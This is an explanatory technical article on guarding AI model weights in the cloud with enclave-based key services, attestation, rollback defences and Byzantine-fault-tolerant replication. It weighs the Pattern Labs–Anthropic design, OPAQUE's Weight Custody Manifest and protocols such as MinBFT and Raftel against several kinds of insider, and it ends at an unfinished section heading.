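# Protecting AI model weights in the cloud with replicated hardware enclaves that hold the keys

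## Encryption keys, hardware enclaves and replicated services

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, and whoever copies them can run the model. The largest models have hundreds of billions to a few trillion weights, according to *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) write that weights represent billions of dollars in training investment and could enable significant harm if stolen. Their research agenda, *AI Security Priorities*, draws on interviews with industry and government experts.

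Companies often run these models on computers that belong to a cloud provider such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft, so people outside the company administer the machines. One defence is to store the weights in encrypted form and leave the key with a *key service*, which decides who receives it. The service releases the key only to an *enclave*, an isolated region of a computer that the hardware stops even the machine's administrator from accessing. The weights are then about as safe as the key service. Running copies of the service on several machines that have to agree with one another should let it survive the loss or corruption of a few of them. It is harder to say whether the weights would stay secret in that case, because that depends on exactly what an attacker has taken over.

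### Two layers of keys

Many people and programs can reach the places where weights are stored, such as storage buckets and backups. Encryption makes a copied file useless to anyone without the key, so the owner can keep the encrypted file under lighter security than the machine that runs the model. But Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that a thief can keep the encrypted file and wait for a later compromise of the key service or a breakthrough in code-breaking.

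Cloud systems normally use two keys to protect stored data. Google Cloud's *Envelope encryption* describes the procedure. The owner generates a data key on a local machine, encrypts the data with it, and then encrypts, or "wraps", the data key under a second key, called the wrapping key here and the key encryption key by Google. The owner stores the encrypted data and the wrapped data key together, but the wrapping key never leaves the key service. To read the data, a program sends the wrapped data key to the service, gets the unwrapped data key back, and decrypts the data itself. The reasons for using two keys are mostly practical. Google's service accepts at most 64 kibibytes per request, which is enough for a key but far too little for a file of weights. One wrapping key can also cover many data keys, which gives the owner a single place to restrict and audit access.

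Anyone who steals the stored file probably gets the wrapped data key with it, and then needs only the wrapping key to decrypt the weights. NIST's *Recommendation for Key Management* (2025), a draft from the US standards agency, compares a key to the combination of a safe, since even the strongest safe is no help once an adversary knows the combination. With a key service, though, Pattern Labs and Anthropic observe that decrypting the weights depends on having permission under the service's policy rather than knowing the key. An adversary who gains that permission can therefore decrypt the weights without learning the key. Designs for encrypting weights may not address how to protect the key service. *CryptoTensors* (2025), which presents an encrypted file format for model weights, assumes the service is trustworthy and puts its protection out of scope.

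Encryption in storage also does not protect weights in use, because the processor has to work on the unencrypted numbers. Methods for computing on encrypted data exist, but *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) puts their overhead at roughly 100 to 10,000 times, which rules them out for large models that must answer quickly. The decrypted weights must therefore be held on a machine that someone administers.

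### The insiders at issue

Four kinds of insider matter here, and a defence against one may do little against another. An outside attacker who recruits an insider or steals their account gets that insider's powers.

A *cloud administrator with software control* manages the hypervisor, the program that runs many customers' virtual machines on one computer. According to Forough and colleagues, a provider with that access can read a model's weights in unencrypted form without special hardware to prevent it, whatever protections the application has. The administrator can also stop programs, start extra copies of them and replace files on disk.

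A *technician with physical access* can open the computer and attach equipment to it. Much enclave research leaves this person out. *ROLLBACCINE* (Chu, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2025), for instance, assumes that attackers cannot use physical attacks on the hardware, and describes its assumptions as standard for such systems.

An *administrator at the model's owner* may hold broad rights over the company's cloud account. Pattern Labs and Anthropic give the example of an attacker who compromises such an account, which has access to both the encrypted weights and the key service. The attacker then needs only "a simple policy edit" to gain the right to decrypt the weights.

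A *person who can change the key policy* may have no other special access. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that anyone allowed to edit the policy can technically decrypt the weights, even when the policy is correct. In a small company, the same employee might fill this role and the previous one, but a company can separate the two, and some purpose-built systems do.

A recent case gives AI companies some reason to take insider threats seriously. In October 2026 the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer on suspicion of planting a recording device in a company conference room (CBS News, *FBI arrests OpenAI employee for allegedly planting recording device in company offices*, 2026). Researchers in *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) concluded that AI companies need tighter controls on employee access to sensitive information. The allegation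 does not involve model weights.

### Enclaves, attestation and sealing

An enclave, also called a trusted execution environment (TEE), is an isolated virtual machine or region of memory. The processor encrypts the enclave's memory and blocks attempts by the operating system or hypervisor to read it. Products differ in how much they enclose. Intel's SGX protects selected parts of a program. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, so customers can run existing software unchanged but must trust more code. Nvidia's H100 extends the protection to the graphics processor, where the weights are used. The experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked this kind of protection for AI systems fourth in importance among the field's priorities.

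The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) uses "enclave" in a different sense. Its "Weight Enclave" is an isolated network of machines in a single facility, which is much larger than a processor enclave.

*Attestation* is a hardware-signed statement of which code an enclave is running. When the enclave loads, the processor computes a short fingerprint of the program and signs it with a key that traces back to the manufacturer or the cloud provider. A key service can check the fingerprint against the list in its policy and release the encryption key only if it finds a match. Attestation identifies the code but doesn't measure its quality. A genuine enclave with a known security flaw will pass as long as its fingerprint is on the list, so the owner has to remove the fingerprint promptly when someone finds a flaw.

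An enclave's memory is lost when the machine loses power. To preserve its state, the enclave can *seal* it, which means encrypting it with a key that the processor derives for the enclave and storing the result on an ordinary disk. On SGX, the sealing key depends on the individual machine and on the identity of either the program or its developer. *The Real Menace of Cloning Attacks on SGX Applications* (Briongos, Karame and colleagues, 2026) explains that an enclave on a different machine therefore cannot open the sealed data, and that sealing does not guarantee that the data is the latest version.

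### Rollback

That gap permits *rollback*, in which someone gives an enclave an old but validly encrypted version of its own state. Chu and colleagues illustrate it with a program that checks a PIN and blocks the account after ten guesses, keeping its count on disk so that the limit survives a restart. A hostile administrator can get around the limit without breaking the encryption or the processor, by crashing the enclave, restoring the file from before the count went up, and starting the enclave again. The old file decrypts correctly and contains the lower count, so the administrator can repeat the process and keep guessing without limit.

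The main rollback risk in a key service is the return of an old policy. Suppose the owner removes a flawed enclave version from the approved list on Tuesday. If an administrator can restart the key service with Monday's sealed policy, the service will again release the key to the flawed version. Briongos and colleagues examined 72 SGX applications and listed an enclave-based key-management system, SGX-KMS, as vulnerable to both rollback and *cloning*, in which an administrator runs two copies of the same enclave on one machine. The processor provides no way to tell the copies apart. Of the 14 applications they found vulnerable to cloning, three already used a *monotonic counter*, a hardware counter that only goes up, and were safe against rollback.

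Forbidding every return to an old state would be too strict. In *It's a Feature, Not a Bug*, Burke, Vahldiek-Oberwagner and colleagues (2025) point out that operators also roll systems back for good reasons, such as recovering from corruption or a bad configuration, and that earlier protections treat these rollbacks as attacks too.

### Why one enclave is a poor sole keeper

Pattern Labs and Anthropic mention that an enclave that never shuts down can store a wrapping key only in its encrypted memory. If no other enclave holds the key, one power failure destroys it, and the owner loses access to every weight file that depends on it. The owner could keep a spare copy elsewhere, but the copy would need just as much protection.

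Sealing the key to disk protects it from a power failure, but only the same machine can unseal it, so the key is still lost if the processor dies. Moving an enclave to new hardware requires a special procedure. *Migrating SGX Enclaves with Persistent State* (2018) notes that one earlier procedure did not transfer sealed data at all, and that transferring the data without its monotonic counters can allow rollback.

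*Rollback and Forking Detection for Trusted Execution Environments using Lightweight Collective Memory* (2017) describes a problem with monotonic counters. If a server crashes after the counter goes up but before the matching state reaches storage, the restarted enclave finds the same mismatch it would find after a rollback attack. The designer has to make the enclave either refuse to start, which may lose the key, or accept state that may be old. Briongos and colleagues add that SGX machines in the cloud don't offer hardware counters.

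The owner can run the key service in enclaves on several machines, called *replicas*, which keep the same state and agree on each change to it. If one machine fails, the others still have the key and can pass it to a replacement. If one restarts with an old policy, comparing it with the others reveals the rollback. *ROTE* (2017) argued more generally that a single machine cannot prevent rollback efficiently, but that several can help one another prevent it. Under its assumptions, an attacker has to reset every participating machine to its initial state to succeed. *Nimble*, by Angel, Basu and colleagues, similarly replicates a small enclave-protected ledger, which other programs use to check that their stored data is current. The ledger stays available when a minority of its replicas fail.

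Detecting a rollback is weaker than recovering from one. With what Chu and colleagues call rollback detection, a program never runs on old data, but it may lose its current data and be unable to continue. A key service with only this property would protect the weights from a thief, but the owner might also lose access to them. Recovery requires that at least one other machine still has the current data.

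### Faults and quorums

How many replica failures a replicated service can survive depends on how the replicas fail. In a *crash fault*, a replica stops. In a *Byzantine fault*, a replica may do anything, including sending false messages or working together with other faulty replicas. A particularly troublesome form of Byzantine fault is *equivocation*, in which a replica sends conflicting messages to different replicas. For example, it might report to one replica that the latest policy change removed an enclave version and to another that the same change added it.

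Replicated services prevent contradictory changes by requiring a *quorum*, the number of replicas that must agree before a change counts. Designers set this number high enough that any two quorums overlap, so two conflicting changes cannot both reach a quorum. Protocols for crash faults typically need more than half of the replicas to be working, and protocols for Byzantine faults need more than two thirds.

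A hostile operator running an enclave can cause faults that are worse than a crash but less severe than a full Byzantine fault. If the hardware's protections work, the operator controls the machine but not the code inside the enclave. *Engraft* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2022) describes an operator who can start, suspend and stop enclaves and feed them stale files, but cannot read or alter a computation under way. Dinis defines a separate fault model for this intermediate case, "restart-rollback", because ordinary crash-tolerant replication does not protect against rollback. Cloning makes the problem worse, because two genuine copies of one enclave can receive different inputs and give different people different answers.

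### A minority of what?

The claim that a service survives the compromise of a minority can refer to a minority of machines, operators or hardware types. If five replicas run in five data centres of one cloud provider, the loss of two machines leaves a working majority, but an administrator with control across the provider's fleet can reach all five. Spreading the replicas over five providers prevents any single administrator from doing that. If all five replicas still use the same model of processor, however, one flaw in its design exposes every replica that an attacker can get at. It is therefore more useful to count trust domains than machines, where a *trust domain* is a group of machines that one hardware flaw or one operator could compromise together.

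Agreement among replicas is also a different goal from secrecy. Suppose that each of the five replicas holds the whole wrapping key and that any policy change needs three votes. An attacker who can read one enclave's memory gets the key, even though they cannot change the policy and the other four replicas continue to agree. Replication increases exposure to this kind of attack because there are five places to steal the key from instead of one. Wang and colleagues say that the enclaves provide secrecy in their system and the agreement protocol does not. *Secret sharing* splits a secret into shares so that a set number are needed to rebuild it and fewer reveal nothing. It can raise the number of replicas that an attacker must read, at least until someone reassembles the key.

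Unless the service requires other people's approval, agreement among the replicas also does not protect against someone authorized to change the policy, because the replicas will record whatever that person submits.

Assessing any replicated key service requires two numbers. The first is how many machines, operators or hardware types an attacker must control to make the service act on a false or outdated policy. The second is how many the attacker must control to learn the key, which can be as low as one even when the first is a majority.

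## A single key service: the Pattern Labs and Anthropic design and the Weight Custody Manifest

How much replication adds depends on what a single key service can already do. Two public designs deal specifically with model weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic published one in June 2025. OPAQUE, which specializes in running AI inside enclaves, published the other, the Weight Custody Manifest, in September 2026.

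### How an enclave obtains the key

Pattern Labs and Anthropic assume that the attacker may control everything outside the enclave, including the host machine, the network and the storage that holds the encrypted weights. Their paper sketches a system and lists its risks but doesn't report on a working version, so it offers design advice rather than evidence that the design withstands attack.

The program inside the enclave loads a model and answers requests with it. The program is not secret, and an attacker could reverse-engineer it to find any key hidden inside. The owner therefore has to deliver the key after the enclave has started. The delivery goes through the host, because the enclave's only link to the outside is a tunnel that ordinary programs on the host relay. The exchange has four steps:

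1. The enclave opens an encrypted connection to the key service, using a protocol such as TLS, which also secures web traffic.
2. The enclave creates a pair of keys for this one exchange. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the enclave has the private key that decrypts it.
3. The enclave sends the key service the wrapped data key and an attestation. The hardware's signature on the attestation covers both the fingerprint of the enclave's code and the new public key.
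4. The key service checks the attestation against its policy, unwraps the data key, encrypts it with the enclave's public key and sends it back.

The enclave then recovers the data key and decrypts the weights in its own memory.

Putting the public key inside the signed attestation stops the host's administrator from stealing the data key. Otherwise, the administrator could forward a genuine enclave's attestation to the key service with their own public key, then decrypt the data key it sent back. When the signature covers the public key, swapping that key makes the signature invalid. Replaying a recorded attestation doesn't help either, because only the original enclave had the private key needed to decrypt the reply.

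The design depends on careful checks by both the key service and the enclave. If the key service validates the hardware's signature incorrectly, an attacker can substitute a malicious enclave and still pass the check. If the enclave's TLS software fails to check certificates, the host can pose as the key service. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call that kind of interception "potentially devastating", although in the exchange above the interceptor still could not decrypt the data key. The key service must also refuse enclaves started in debug mode, which run on genuine hardware but let an outsider inspect the running program, so nothing in them stays secret.

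Large models run on graphics processors or other accelerators, so the weights also have to reach the accelerator. In one arrangement, the accelerator produces its own attestation and receives the key directly, and the programs on the host only pass along data they cannot read. In another, an enclave on the main processor decrypts the weights and encrypts them again for the accelerator, so the owner has to check two enclaves instead of one. If the accelerator has no enclave of its own, the operator can attach it to the main processor's enclave, but the weights then cross the connection unencrypted. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this last approach "not airtight".

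### Three places to run the key service

The paper considers three options for the key service: the cloud provider's built-in service, a service on a machine that belongs to the model's owner, and a service inside the enclave that runs the model. The choice largely determines who can still get the key.

The cloud provider's service is the most convenient, since some of these services can already check attestations, but it also leaves the most people able to get the key. In the paper's example, an attacker with a compromised administrator account on Amazon's cloud can find the weights in a storage bucket, look up which key protects them and edit that key's policy. The attacker can then decrypt the weights without an enclave or an attestation check. This doesn't require any malfunction, because the attestation requirement was only a setting that the account had the right to change.

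The provider's own staff are a second group. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that a provider has physical and network access to its key service and could bypass the policy. Providers can promise to keep their staff out. Amazon does so in its service terms for the Nitro System, the technology underneath its virtual machines, and the security firm NCC Group has reviewed it. But customers can't easily check such a promise themselves.

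With the second option, the owner runs the key service on its own machine, possibly at a different cloud provider. This stops an attacker who has only the cloud account, and it keeps the key away from the staff of the cloud that runs the model. Pattern Labs and Anthropic write that it "eliminates the risk of policy edits by a threat actor", which seems too strong, because someone at the owner still administers the machine and can presumably edit the policy or read the key from memory. The paper itself lists the compromise of anyone who may edit the policy as a risk, wherever the service runs.

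The owner also takes on work that the cloud provider would otherwise do. It has to secure a connection over an outside network, protect the stored keys, and write code that validates attestations correctly. Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider the last two potentially challenging. A company with a strong security team may benefit overall, but one with a weaker team could end up with a key service that is easier to break into than Amazon's.

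The third option puts the key service inside the enclave that runs the model. The enclave generates the key, which never leaves it. Neither the cloud's administrators nor the owner's can read the key by ordinary means. If the rules for access are part of the enclave's code, editing them changes the code's fingerprint.

One drawback is that the key then shares an enclave with a lot of other software. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that the enclave is endangered by a flaw in any program inside it, including the Linux kernel and machine-learning libraries such as PyTorch. An attacker who exploited such a flaw would get the decrypted weights no matter where the key service ran. With the third option, the attacker might also get the wrapping key, which could decrypt other models or later versions of the same one.

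The owner could avoid this by giving the key service its own enclave, which is not one of the paper's three options. Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* describes a commercial system that runs the model in one protected virtual machine and the key service in another. The key service's enclave can then contain much less code, and the owner can update the model's software without affecting the key.

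### Why the strictest requirements create a storage problem

In its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*, the research organization RAND defined five security levels. The top two, SL4 and SL5, are for models whose theft would be dangerous enough to require protection from state-backed attackers. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, RAND's conditions for these levels include enclaves with protection against physical attack, audited and signed code, and a key that the enclave itself generates and stores. Neither a cloud provider's key service nor an ordinary machine at the owner's site meets the key condition. Their paper concludes that SL4 and SL5 effectively require the third option. A key service in a separate enclave might also qualify under a looser reading of the condition, but the paper does not discuss it.

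An enclave that holds the key can lose it when it restarts. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that some enclaves based on virtual machines have no lasting storage and no way to reproduce the same secret random number after a restart. Either would be enough to recover the key. An enclave that could reproduce the number could derive the same key from it each time it started, much as an SGX enclave does when it unseals its state. An enclave with neither has to stay on permanently, and the paper says only that this "introduces further engineering complications".

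Software updates are probably one of the hardest of these complications. Installing a security fix normally means starting a new version of the program with empty memory, so the old version must pass it the key. To do this safely, the old version must check whether the new one should have the key, just as a key service does for any other enclave. An owner who never updates avoids the handover but keeps running software with known flaws.

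Companies usually finish training a model outside any enclave, so an unencrypted copy of the weights exists before the key service can protect them. For the most sensitive models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest either hardening the training servers and destroying the unencrypted copy as soon as the weights are encrypted, or training the model inside an enclave. They treat the details of both options as outside their paper's scope. They also warn that insecure backups may defeat the arrangement, since an insider who finds one doesn't need the key.

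### Retired enclaves and old permissions

Owners replace enclave programs as they find and fix bugs, and they must update the key service's policy each time. If an owner stops using a version with a known flaw but forgets to remove its fingerprint from the policy, an attacker who controls a host can start the old version again. The key service releases the key to it, and the attacker uses the flaw to take over the enclave from outside. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this a "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave" attack.

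Removing the fingerprint blocks only future requests. An enclave that has already received the data key still has it. The owner can re-encrypt the weights under a new data key, but anyone who kept a copy of the old encrypted file could still open it with the old key. Rolling back the key service could also undo the removal.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic also recommend logging every use of the key service to decrypt weights. A log could reveal a theft and help investigators trace it, but a thief needs only one successful release. For especially risky models, they suggest keeping the key service offline and connecting it only when an enclave needs to load the weights. An insider would then have fewer chances to send an unauthorized request. This would suit a model that runs on a few long-lived machines better than a public service that starts new machines all day. It would do little to prevent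 theft by the person who connects the service.

### What a matching fingerprint leaves open

An insider who can change the enclave's code before the owner approves it doesn't need to change the policy. The owner would compute the altered program's fingerprint and add it to the policy, and every later check would succeed. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call the computers that build the enclave program "an extremely fruitful target" because malicious code added there ends up next to the decrypted weights.

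They seem to prefer a *reproducible build*, in which the same source code always produces exactly the same program. Several parties can then build the program separately and compare results, which would reveal a tampered build machine. They also suggest analysing the finished program to see whether it matches the source, or using a program that a trusted third party has already checked. None of these helps if the source code itself contains a hidden way to copy out the weights, so the owner has to rely on people reviewing the code to find it.

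A fingerprint may also cover less than the owner expects. Confidential AI ran into this with Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software across many machines. The company treats each machine as one enclave, and the attestation covers only the software present when the machine starts, not programs that start later. Two such programs on the same machine therefore present identical attestations, and a key service that relied on these alone could give one program's secrets to the other.

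Confidential AI solves this by giving each program its own identity and including that identity in the attestation. The company could not rely on Kubernetes to identify programs, because Kubernetes administrators are among the people the system has to keep out. A model owner with a similar setup needs to know whether its policy approves a machine or a particular program. If it approves a machine, any insider who can start a program there may be able to get the key.

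### The Weight Custody Manifest

The Pattern Labs and Anthropic design is mostly meant for a company running its own model on a rented cloud, while OPAQUE's Weight Custody Manifest (WCM) is for companies that hand a model to a customer. Pogorelec (2026), in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, explains that some customers insist on running models on infrastructure they control, sometimes within their own country's borders. Once the developer hands over the weights, it has a contract but no technical means of enforcing it. Under WCM, the insiders the developer has to guard against are the customer's administrators.

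OPAQUE released WCM as an early specification, with software for using it and a public set of tests. Imran Siddique, the company's chief platform officer, explains WCM in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure* (2026). It involves three parties: the *builder*, who made the model; the *custodian*, who operates the key service (which WCM calls a broker); and the customer, who runs the machines.

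The manifest is a file that identifies the weights and sets the conditions for releasing their key. It lists the fingerprints of approved serving programs and the hardware evidence that an enclave must provide. Both the builder and the custodian sign it. This improves on the Amazon example, where a single account could rewrite the policy. Changing a fingerprint in a signed manifest invalidates both signatures, so a dishonest employee would need access to both organizations' signing keys.

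The custodian also tells the broker in advance which manifest to use, a step known as pinning. Without it, a customer could submit their own manifest, with valid signatures from keys they had made themselves. Siddique writes that valid signatures alone can't establish the authority of a policy supplied by the requester. Pinning should also block an older manifest that both parties signed but have since replaced, as long as the broker's record of the current one is up to date.

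When an enclave requests the key, the broker sends it a *challenge*, a random value used only for that request. The enclave's attestation must include the challenge, the fingerprint of its code and a temporary public key. If the manifest requires a protected graphics processor, the enclave must also provide evidence from that processor. The broker checks that the signatures trace back to the hardware makers, that nobody has revoked the relevant certificates, and that the evidence is fresh. It then encrypts the model key so that only this enclave can decrypt it. This closely resembles the exchange that Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe, but the challenge gives the broker a direct way to reject an old attestation.

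#### Withdrawing access

WCM does more than the 2025 design to control keys already in use. According to Siddique's article for the Agentic AI Foundation, an enclave has to renew its authorization at set intervals. If it fails to renew, it must stop running the model and wipe the key from its memory. A builder can therefore withdraw access without the customer's cooperation by having the broker refuse the next renewal.

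This relies on the enclave's code to carry out the wipe and on the enclave having an accurate clock. Siddique says companies using WCM have to connect renewal to their own serving software and to a suitable clock. A customer who could slow or reset that clock might be able to delay the deadline. He also cautions that a status change in OPAQUE's Python software doesn't prove the key is gone from memory. Wiping the key doesn't remove weights the enclave has already decrypted, so the serving software has to clear those too.

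#### What OPAQUE has tested

According to Pogorelec, OPAQUE says it ran the full exchange on an Nvidia H100 and on separate AMD and Intel servers in Microsoft's and Google's clouds. If accurate, the company's account suggests that the protocol works with real attestations from several manufacturers, but not that it can resist a customer who is trying to break it. OPAQUE also says that two independent builds of its software gave identical results across 5,948 files. As Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out, this lets others check that nobody tampered with the build, but identical builds can share the same bug.

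The public materials show much less than the hardware runs did. In the example that comes with the Weight Custody Manifest (WCM), the broker and the model's software run together as one ordinary program, with made-up attestations and a placeholder key. Siddique ran it twice, and the broker released the key for an approved fingerprint and refused it for a different one. He says this demonstrates the policy check but not that any hardware kept a secret.

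The public test suite contains 91 checks, which cover the manifest's signatures, the rules for releasing keys, what the enclave does with a key afterwards, and models derived from other models. OPAQUE's software passes all of them. The tests use attestations that trace back to artificial certificates rather than to Intel's or AMD's, and they skip the cryptographic checks for graphics processors. Siddique describes the result as a self-test, not an independent certification. The result is reasonable evidence that the code follows the specification, but a developer would have to test a particular server separately to find out whether that server protects the weights.

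Two further gaps would remain even if every test used real hardware. Siddique points out that running an approved program in an enclave does not remove any function it has for exporting the weights. Pogorelec notes that a broker cannot tell when an attacker has made a valid signature with a key stolen from the hardware.

### Which insiders a single key service stops

A single key service works best against people who run the machines but don't control the key. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, part of the chipmaker's guidance on running models in protected virtual machines, lists such people as staff with privileged access to the host, storage, network or data centre, and support staff. None of them should be able to see the weights or the key through normal administrative tools. For a cloud administrator, this holds only if the key service is outside the provider's control, so the provider's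 built-in service is a poor choice for an owner who distrusts the provider.

NVIDIA notes that enclaves still cannot stop the same administrator from switching off the machine, blocking the network or refusing to start the enclave. A single key service adds another point of failure, because no new enclave can load the weights while the service is unavailable.

NVIDIA's design is not meant to protect against physical attacks, such as those by technicians with access to the machines. Nor is it meant to protect against side channels, which are ways of inferring secrets from things like timing or patterns of memory use. The location of the key service makes little difference to a physical attack, since the machine that runs the model holds the decrypted weights in memory.

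An administrator at the organization that owns the model can defeat the arrangement if their account controls both the stored weights and the key policy. Moving the key service to a separately managed machine prevents this only if the same administrator doesn't also manage that machine. Developers who can change the enclave's code before it is approved remain a risk in every version.

The person who controls the key policy is the hardest insider to stop. NVIDIA states that its design does not protect against a compromised key-release administrator. WCM's two signatures help because neither the builder nor the custodian can approve a new program alone, but they protect the manifest, not the broker. The broker must have the key to release it, so unless the broker also runs in an enclave, its administrator may be able to take the key without changing the manifest.

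Such a theft is harder when different people have access to the key and the encrypted weights. In NVIDIA's scheme, the organization that releases keys does not administer the host machines by default. A dishonest employee of that organization could learn the key but would still need the encrypted weights, which a storage administrator could copy but not decrypt.

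## How many compromised machines a group of enclaves can tolerate

If the key service runs on several machines that have to agree, an attacker must control more machines to make the service act on a false or outdated policy. For several kinds of misbehaviour, researchers have worked out exactly how many compromised machines a group can tolerate and still agree correctly. These limits don't cover the secrecy of the key.

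### Why seven machines tolerate only two malicious ones

Suppose seven machines hold the key service's policy, and the owner wants the service to stay available and consistent even if two of them are malicious. Those two may never reply, so the service can wait for at most five votes before making a change. Any two groups of five out of seven share at least three machines, because 5 + 5 − 7 = 3. At most two of those three are malicious, so at least one is honest, and an honest machine votes for only one version of a given change. Two conflicting changes therefore can't both get five votes.

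Three malicious machines are too many. The service could then wait for at most four votes, and two groups of four may have just one machine in common. If that machine is malicious, it can vote to remove a flawed enclave version in one group and to keep it in the other. Each group gets its four votes and goes ahead, so the service ends up with two conflicting policies.

If *f* of *n* machines may be faulty, a quorum can have at most *n* − *f* members, and two quorums of that size share at least *n* − 2*f*. If the faulty machines may be malicious, the overlap must include an honest machine, so it needs at least *f* + 1 members, and *n* must be at least 3*f* + 1. If machines only crash, one shared member is enough, as Gupta, Rahnama and colleagues (2023) note in *Dissecting BFT Consensus* (BFT stands for Byzantine fault tolerance). The minimum *n* is then 2*f* + 1, so seven machines can tolerate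 three crashes.

An owner who would rather the service stop than make a mistake can require more votes. If a change needs six votes out of seven, any two quorums share at least five machines, so an attacker would need to control five to get conflicting changes through. But two unresponsive machines could then block every change.

Many commercial systems are designed to tolerate only crashes. In *Scalable Byzantine Consensus via Hardware-assisted Secret Sharing* (2016), Liu, Li and colleagues give Google and Amazon as examples, and suggest that this is partly because people don't see malicious machines as a major concern in well-maintained data centres. That reasoning doesn't apply to an owner of model weights who is worried about the data centre's own staff.

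### How a trusted counter prevents equivocation

The stricter limit exists because malicious machines can equivocate, meaning they can send conflicting messages to different machines. *Efficient Byzantine Fault Tolerance using Trusted Execution Environment* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with three machines. A malicious leader sends different proposals to machines B and C, and tells each that it voted for the proposal that machine received. B and C each count two votes out of three, so they carry out different proposals. If malicious machines couldn't send conflicting messages, it would again be enough for any two quorums to share one machine, and seven machines would tolerate three malicious ones with quorums of four.

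MinBFT, a protocol that Veronese, Correia and colleagues described in *Efficient Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (2013), achieves this with very little trusted hardware. Each replica has a tamper-resistant component that contains little more than a counter and a key for certifying messages. The rest of the replica's software runs outside the component, and an attacker may control all of it. Each time the replica sends a protocol message, the component raises the counter by one and certifies the message together with the new number. It never reuses a number, skips one or goes backwards.

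To change the stored state, a client sends a request to all the replicas. The leader's component assigns the request a number, and the leader sends the certified result to the other replicas. Each replica that accepts it sends out its own certified message. A replica carries out the request once it has *f* + 1 matching messages (four in a group of seven), and the client waits for the same number of matching replies. If *f* + 1 replicas suspect that the leader is faulty, they replace it.

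A malicious leader can still write two contradictory messages, but the counter forces it to give them different numbers, and honest replicas process each sender's messages in order without gaps. *Vivisecting the Dissection* (Bessani, Correia and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which the contradictory messages have numbers 47 and 55. If the leader hides message 47 from a replica, that replica stops at 46 and waits. If the leader sends the replica both messages, the replica finds the contradiction at 55 and ignores the leader from then on. In either case, no two honest replicas accept different versions.

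The hardest case in the safety proof in Veronese and colleagues' *Efficient Byzantine Fault Tolerance Supplemental Material* is when the leader and the only machine shared by two quorums are both malicious. The pair might try to make one replica carry out an operation as number *i* and another carry out the same operation under a later number. If the second replica has already carried out an operation as number *i*, it must be the same one, because the counter certified only one message with that number, so the replica recognises the later request as a repeat. If it has carried out nothing as number *i*, it has a gap in its sequence and waits.

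Some later protocols prevent contradictory messages instead of exposing them. In Hybster, for example, the trusted component numbers each message according to its place in the protocol and never uses the same number twice, so a replica can't send two different messages for the same place. Replicas can then check each message separately, but Bessani and colleagues note that the trusted component has to be somewhat more complex.

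Veronese and colleagues acknowledge that their protocol has an extra point of failure, because it relies on nobody tampering with the component. They consider this a disadvantage only where an attacker has physical access to a replica, as a cloud technician does. They also want the replicas to run different operating systems and software, since otherwise breaking into all of them would take almost the same effort as breaking into one.

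The damage from a compromised component also depends on which keys it holds. In one version of MinBFT, every component holds the keys that the others use to certify messages, so an attacker who extracted the keys from one component could forge messages from all of them. In the other version, each component signs with its own private key, so an attacker who extracted it could forge messages only from that replica.

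### When only some of the machines have enclaves

MinBFT needs a trusted component in every replica. Cloud providers offer enclaves only on some types of machine and in some regions, so a group spread over several providers may have to include ordinary machines. *Breaking Fault Lines* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2027) presents Raftel, a protocol for such mixed groups, and works out what they can tolerate.

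A group of *n* replicas, of which *m* have enclaves, can tolerate *f* malicious replicas if and only if *n* is at least 3*f* + 1 or *m* is at least 2*f* + 1. The malicious replicas may or may not have enclaves.

A group of ten ordinary machines can tolerate three malicious ones, since 3 × 3 + 1 = 10. Adding enclaves to six of the machines doesn't raise that limit, because six enclaves on their own would tolerate only two malicious machines. Seven or eight enclaves would tolerate three, which is no improvement. A ninth enclave raises the limit to four, and a tenth leaves it there. Wen and colleagues say the limit starts to rise once two-thirds of the group have enclaves, but in a group this small, rounding moves that threshold to nine out of ten.

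The limit for eight enclaves follows from their proof sketch. Suppose a service runs on ten machines, eight of them with enclaves, and is meant to tolerate four malicious machines. The enclaves are divided into two groups of four, A and B. The attacker controls the two ordinary machines and delays all messages between A and B. Group A can't distinguish a slow B from four malicious machines that have gone silent. Because the service is supposed to keep working with four silent machines, A has to proceed with the votes of the two ordinary machines, and so does B. The ordinary machines send conflicting votes to A and B, and the two groups reach different results. The attacker controls only two machines, fewer than the four the service was supposed to tolerate.

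With nine enclaves the attack fails. Only one machine can equivocate, and the other nine don't fit into two groups of four.

Raftel accepts two kinds of quorum, one made up only of enclaves and one made up of any replicas. With nine enclaves out of ten replicas and a limit of four faults, it needs five votes from enclaves or six from any replicas. Every pair of quorums then shares at least one enclave. With six enclaves out of ten and a limit of three faults, it needs four votes from enclaves or seven from any replicas. The six enclaves don't let the group survive more faults, but they let it decide with four votes instead of seven when enough of them respond.

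Wen and colleagues tested Raftel on up to 97 cloud machines with SGX. On an emulated long-distance network, where a message and its reply took about 100 milliseconds, Raftel handled up to 625 transactions per second with delays below 670 milliseconds. In the largest group, its delay was 61 percent lower than that of HotStuff, a well-known protocol that doesn't use enclaves. The paper gives the gain in throughput as "up to 1.02×", which presumably means an increase of about 102 percent, since it also reports a gain of up to 308 transactions per second. Running the trusted code inside SGX instead of outside it reduced throughput by 3 to 6 percent.

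These speeds are probably more than a key service needs, since its policy changes rarely and new enclaves can wait a second for a key. The experiments provide less evidence about resilience. The main tests used only one more enclave than the number of faults, far too few to raise the number of faults the group can tolerate. The researchers crashed leaders, and the service recovered within about four seconds, but they didn't test machines that equivocate. Only the proof supports the claim that ten replicas, nine of them with enclaves, can tolerate four malicious ones.

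### A hostile host with an intact enclave

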